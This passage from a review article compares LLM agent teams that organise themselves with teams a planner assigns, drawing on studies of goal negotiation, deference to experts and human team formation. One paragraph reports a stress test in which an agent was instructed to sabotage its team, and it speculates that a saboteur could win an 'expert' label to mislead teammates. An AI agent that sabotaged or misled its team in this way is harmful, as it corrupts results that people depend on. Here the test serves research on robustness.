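The experiment also calls for caution because its tasks were synthetic, and Dochkina warns that a language model may grade long answers too generously. The grading could also favour the sequential protocol because its last agent sees everything and can fix gaps and contradictions, whereas agents working at the same time can't. The sequential protocol is also slow, since sixteen agents need sixteen consecutive rounds of model calls, while a coordinated team needs two.

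### Choosing goals

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using trials in which agents sometimes competed for the same goal. In one version of each trial, a fixed rule settled the conflict in favour of the agent with the lowest number, and in the other, the agents settled it themselves.

With all seven models tested, the teams finished between 0.28 and 2.76 steps sooner on average when the agents decided. With five of the models, the agents reached agreement on more than 90% of conflicts in the first round. With one small Llama model, however, the agents' decisions improved the average but led to fewer perfect results than the rule did (135 instead of 145).

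The lowest-number rule ignores which agent is better placed, so it is a poor test of what a planner could do. The best possible assignment of goals would have taken 13.17 steps on average, and a simple greedy method without a language model took 16.11. Teams running on either of the two Llama models were slower than the greedy method, even when they settled conflicts themselves. The agents therefore did better than the lowest-number rule, but a planner that could compute the best assignment would do at least as well as any of them.

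### Weighing one another's answers

Pappu and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, fixed the membership and assigned no roles. Four agents answered separately, discussed the problem for four rounds and then answered again, and the majority answer became the team's. The agents could choose how far to change their own answers after hearing the others.

A team might do worse than its expert because its members don't know who the expert is, or because they know but don't follow the expert's advice. To separate these causes, the researchers ran each task with and without telling the team who the expert was. The improvement from naming the expert measures the failure to identify expertise, and the remaining shortfall measures the failure to use it.

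In three exercises borrowed from psychology, one agent received the expert information. In two of the exercises, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. The error is the sum of how many places each item is from its correct position.

| Exercise | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Expert alone | Lost by not identifying | Lost by not using |
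|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 25.1 | 25.4 | 14.8 | none | 10.6 |
| Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20.0 | 1.2 | 10.6 |
| Student president | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Telling teams which member was the expert helped little on the two survival exercises. Transcripts suggest that this was because members sought compromises instead of deferring to the expert. For example, when the expert refused to move a heating unit up the Moon list, another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon and president exercises, teams fell further short of their expert when members proposed more compromises, and came closer when they deferred more. Larger teams also did worse relative to their expert.

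When all four agents had the expert information, the team's error on the Moon exercise was 16.2, close to a single expert's 15.0, so discussion itself wasn't the problem. These exercises used two small models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so newer models may behave differently.

The second half of the study used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, with teams that included stronger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The best member could now change from question to question. The last column of this table shows how often at least one member was right, which is the score a team would get if it always followed a correct member.

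| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

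In the paper's tests, teams that were told which member was the expert beat their best single model on four of the five benchmarks. They still fell 3.7% to 24.2% short of the ceiling in the last column, which no single model reached. Teams that did not know who the expert was fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the same ceiling. The paper is best known for presenting this larger range as the gap between teams and their best member even when they know who it is, but its figures don't support that claim.

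That result doesn't clearly favour the teams either, because the researchers chose the expert for each question by checking which members had answered correctly, and a real team has no answer key. Without this help, the teams scored slightly below their best model on four benchmarks and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500, where one member was right only a third of the time. With 100 questions, the sampling error on each score is around four points, so only the MATH-500 gap is large enough to take seriously.

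The benchmark results also weaken the claim that using expertise is the main difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, telling teams who the expert was raised their scores by more than the gap that still remained to the ceiling, so identifying the expert was the larger problem for these teams. On MATH-500, for instance, scores rose by 12 points and ended 4 points below the ceiling.

The rules also caused part of the failure to use expertise. Every member had an equal vote at the end, so an expert who failed to persuade the others was outvoted. A planner could let the expert decide instead. When Pappu and colleagues tuned the instructions automatically, the best instructions for the Moon exercise were to copy the expert's ranking. This reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, still higher than the expert's own 13.6. But copying the expert adds nothing to what the expert can do alone.

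The tendency to compromise has the advantage of protecting a team against a bad member. When one member received the worst possible ranking and an instruction to sabotage the team, the results on the two survival exercises hardly worsened. The evidence is limited, with three runs per condition and no expert in the team. Equal weighting limits a saboteur's influence in the same way that it limits an expert's. A team trained to defer to whoever is labelled the expert would presumably be easier to mislead, since a saboteur might get the label.

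A small side experiment in the study tested choice over participation by letting agents sit out any round in which they had nothing to add, while keeping the same members and questions. The average over the five benchmarks rose from 60.8% to 62.8% in teams whose expert was unnamed and fell from 68.0% to 65.8% in teams whose expert was named. Neither change is clearly more than chance, so the right to abstain seems to matter little in teams of four.

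### Choosing teammates

The best experiment on choosing teammates, reported in *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (Boss, Dahlander and colleagues, 2023), involved 939 students in a compulsory course at a German university. Teams of about three spent 11 weeks developing a business proposal. The registered plan, *Choosing Team Members versus Ideas* (Dahlander and Ihl, 2016), distinguishes teams that students chose themselves ("endogenous choice") from teams assigned in advance ("exogenous pre-assignment").

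The experiment randomised which students could choose their teammates and which could choose their business idea. Those who could choose teammates had about half an hour in a hallway to find them, and a bell rang every two minutes to encourage them to talk to someone new. The others got random teammates. Students who couldn't choose their idea got one of 15 prepared ideas. There were 310 teams, and three experienced entrepreneurs or investors graded each proposal without knowing who had written it.

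The table shows the average effect on the grades, in standard deviations, compared with students who chose neither.

| | Assigned idea | Chosen idea |
|---|---|---|
| Random teammates | 0 | +0.40 |
| Chosen teammates | +0.20 | +0.10 |

Letting students choose their teammates raised the grade by 0.20 when the idea was fixed, but lowered it by 0.30 when they also chose the idea.

The gain of 0.20 is less certain than the loss. It is only marginally significant in the more cautious of the two main analyses, and it was 0.05 before adjustments for differences between mentors, evaluators and student cohorts.

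Boss and colleagues suggest that teams with both choices became overconfident. These students rated their project's chance of success 14 percentage points higher than students with no choice did, while the evaluators saw no significant difference. This explanation fits the results but remains a guess, because the experiment did not vary confidence separately. Self-chosen teams were also more alike in gender and field of study, but this accounted for little of the drop.

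Random assignment is also the weakest form of planning. The experiment compared students who chose their teammates only with students assigned at random, so it can't show whether self-chosen teams would do better than teams assigned by a teacher who knew everyone's skills. Boss and colleagues reasonably defend this baseline by arguing that real managers often know little about who suits a new task.

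Studies of online workers mostly reach the same conclusion and have similar gaps. In *Self-Organizing Teams in Online Work Settings*, Lykourentzou, Vinella and colleagues (2021) had small teams continue a short story in rounds. After each round, everyone voted for the best continuation, and workers could ask to keep or change their teammates. An algorithm then formed the next teams from these requests. These workers produced better stories and were more satisfied than workers in two arrangements that gave them no choice of teammates.

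Workers who could switch also tried out several partners, while those in fixed teams knew only their own. The switchers' advantage may therefore come partly from experience. Lykourentzou and colleagues also describe an experiment by Salehi and co-authors in which an algorithm moved workers between teams, without asking them, to mix viewpoints. The workers disliked being moved, but their designs improved.

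In 2015, Rokicki and co-authors ran the crowdsourcing contest mentioned earlier, in which only the top five earned a reward. It had more than 1,100 participants and tried both random teams and teams that workers helped to put together. According to Andrejczuk and colleagues, the best results came from teams of balanced size combined with individual rewards for the most effective members. That finding concerns team size and pay, so it doesn't show that workers choose better teammates than random assignment would give them.

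Teams that workers formed themselves also did better in a simulated hackathon in *Crowdsourcing Team Formation With Worker-Centered Modeling*, especially when most workers liked to try new teams and preferred similar teammates. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions about workers, so it can't replace a test with real ones.

### From people to language models

Some of the reasons choice helps people don't apply to software. In the student experiment, working with people they already knew accounted for about 18% of the benefit of choosing teammates. Newly started agents have no history with each other, although agents that remember past jobs could develop a similar familiarity. Boss and colleagues also think that having a choice motivated the students, but there is no obvious reason why a language model would work harder because it picked its partner.

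Agents may also choose differently from the students, who tended to pick people like themselves. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, LLM agents with a personality usually picked a partner with a different one, so letting agents choose could produce quite different teams. Those differences may affect results. The paper cites work by Keluskar and co-authors in which teams of disagreeable agents reached up to 66% fewer milestones when developing research ideas, although the drop was smaller on highly structured coding tasks.

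People and models also seem to treat experts differently. Pappu and colleagues cite several studies in which human teams performed as well as their expert once they knew who the expert was, but the language models failed to do this on the ranking exercises. The human results come from other experiments, so the comparison is not exact.

People often know things about themselves and their colleagues that a planner doesn't, and this argument for letting them choose their teams could also apply to agents. An agent might, for example, have studied certain files. But choice helps only if the agent's judgement is good, and the coding agents described earlier often misjudged their own chances of success. Overconfidence, which may have harmed the students, could harm agents too.

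### The missing comparison

To find out whether self-chosen teams do better, researchers would need to give the same pool of agents the same tasks and budget, and vary only who picks the members. No experiment of this kind on language models seems to have been published. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) tested teams with different mixes of human-like personas, but the researchers chose the mixes.

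Two experiments described earlier come close to a fair comparison of assigned and self-organised teams. Salemi and colleagues had the same helpers either volunteer or wait for an assignment, but volunteering cost more and let more helpers see each question. Guo and colleagues compared random teams with teams that agents chose for themselves, but the agents that chose also did extra reasoning about one another's skills. No condition in that experiment had a planner use the same information to pick the best teams.

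A fuller experiment would have four arrangements:

- random teams
- teams picked by a planner with the same information about the agents as the agents have
- teams that the agents choose for themselves
- fresh copies of the agents, placed in the teams that the choosing agents formed

The last arrangement is easy to set up with software, though it would be impossible with people. If the copies did as well as the agents that chose, the benefit would come from who is in the team, not from having had a choice. Comparing the copies with the planner's teams would show whether the agents or the planner picked better members. The computation budget would have to include choosing partners, since computation used for that is not available for the task.

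The planner's information matters most in this design. A planner that could predict exactly what every team would achieve could never do worse than the agents, because it could always assign the teams they would have chosen. The price of stability is never below 1 for the same reason. The comparison is informative only if the planner has incomplete records or the agents have information it lacks.

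The experiment would also need to be large. If teams succeed about 70% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points requires around 3,700 tasks per arrangement, or fewer if every arrangement gets the same tasks. The agents would have to differ in ways that affect the work, because if they are identical copies of one model, all teams of the same size are interchangeable and it makes no difference who picks them.
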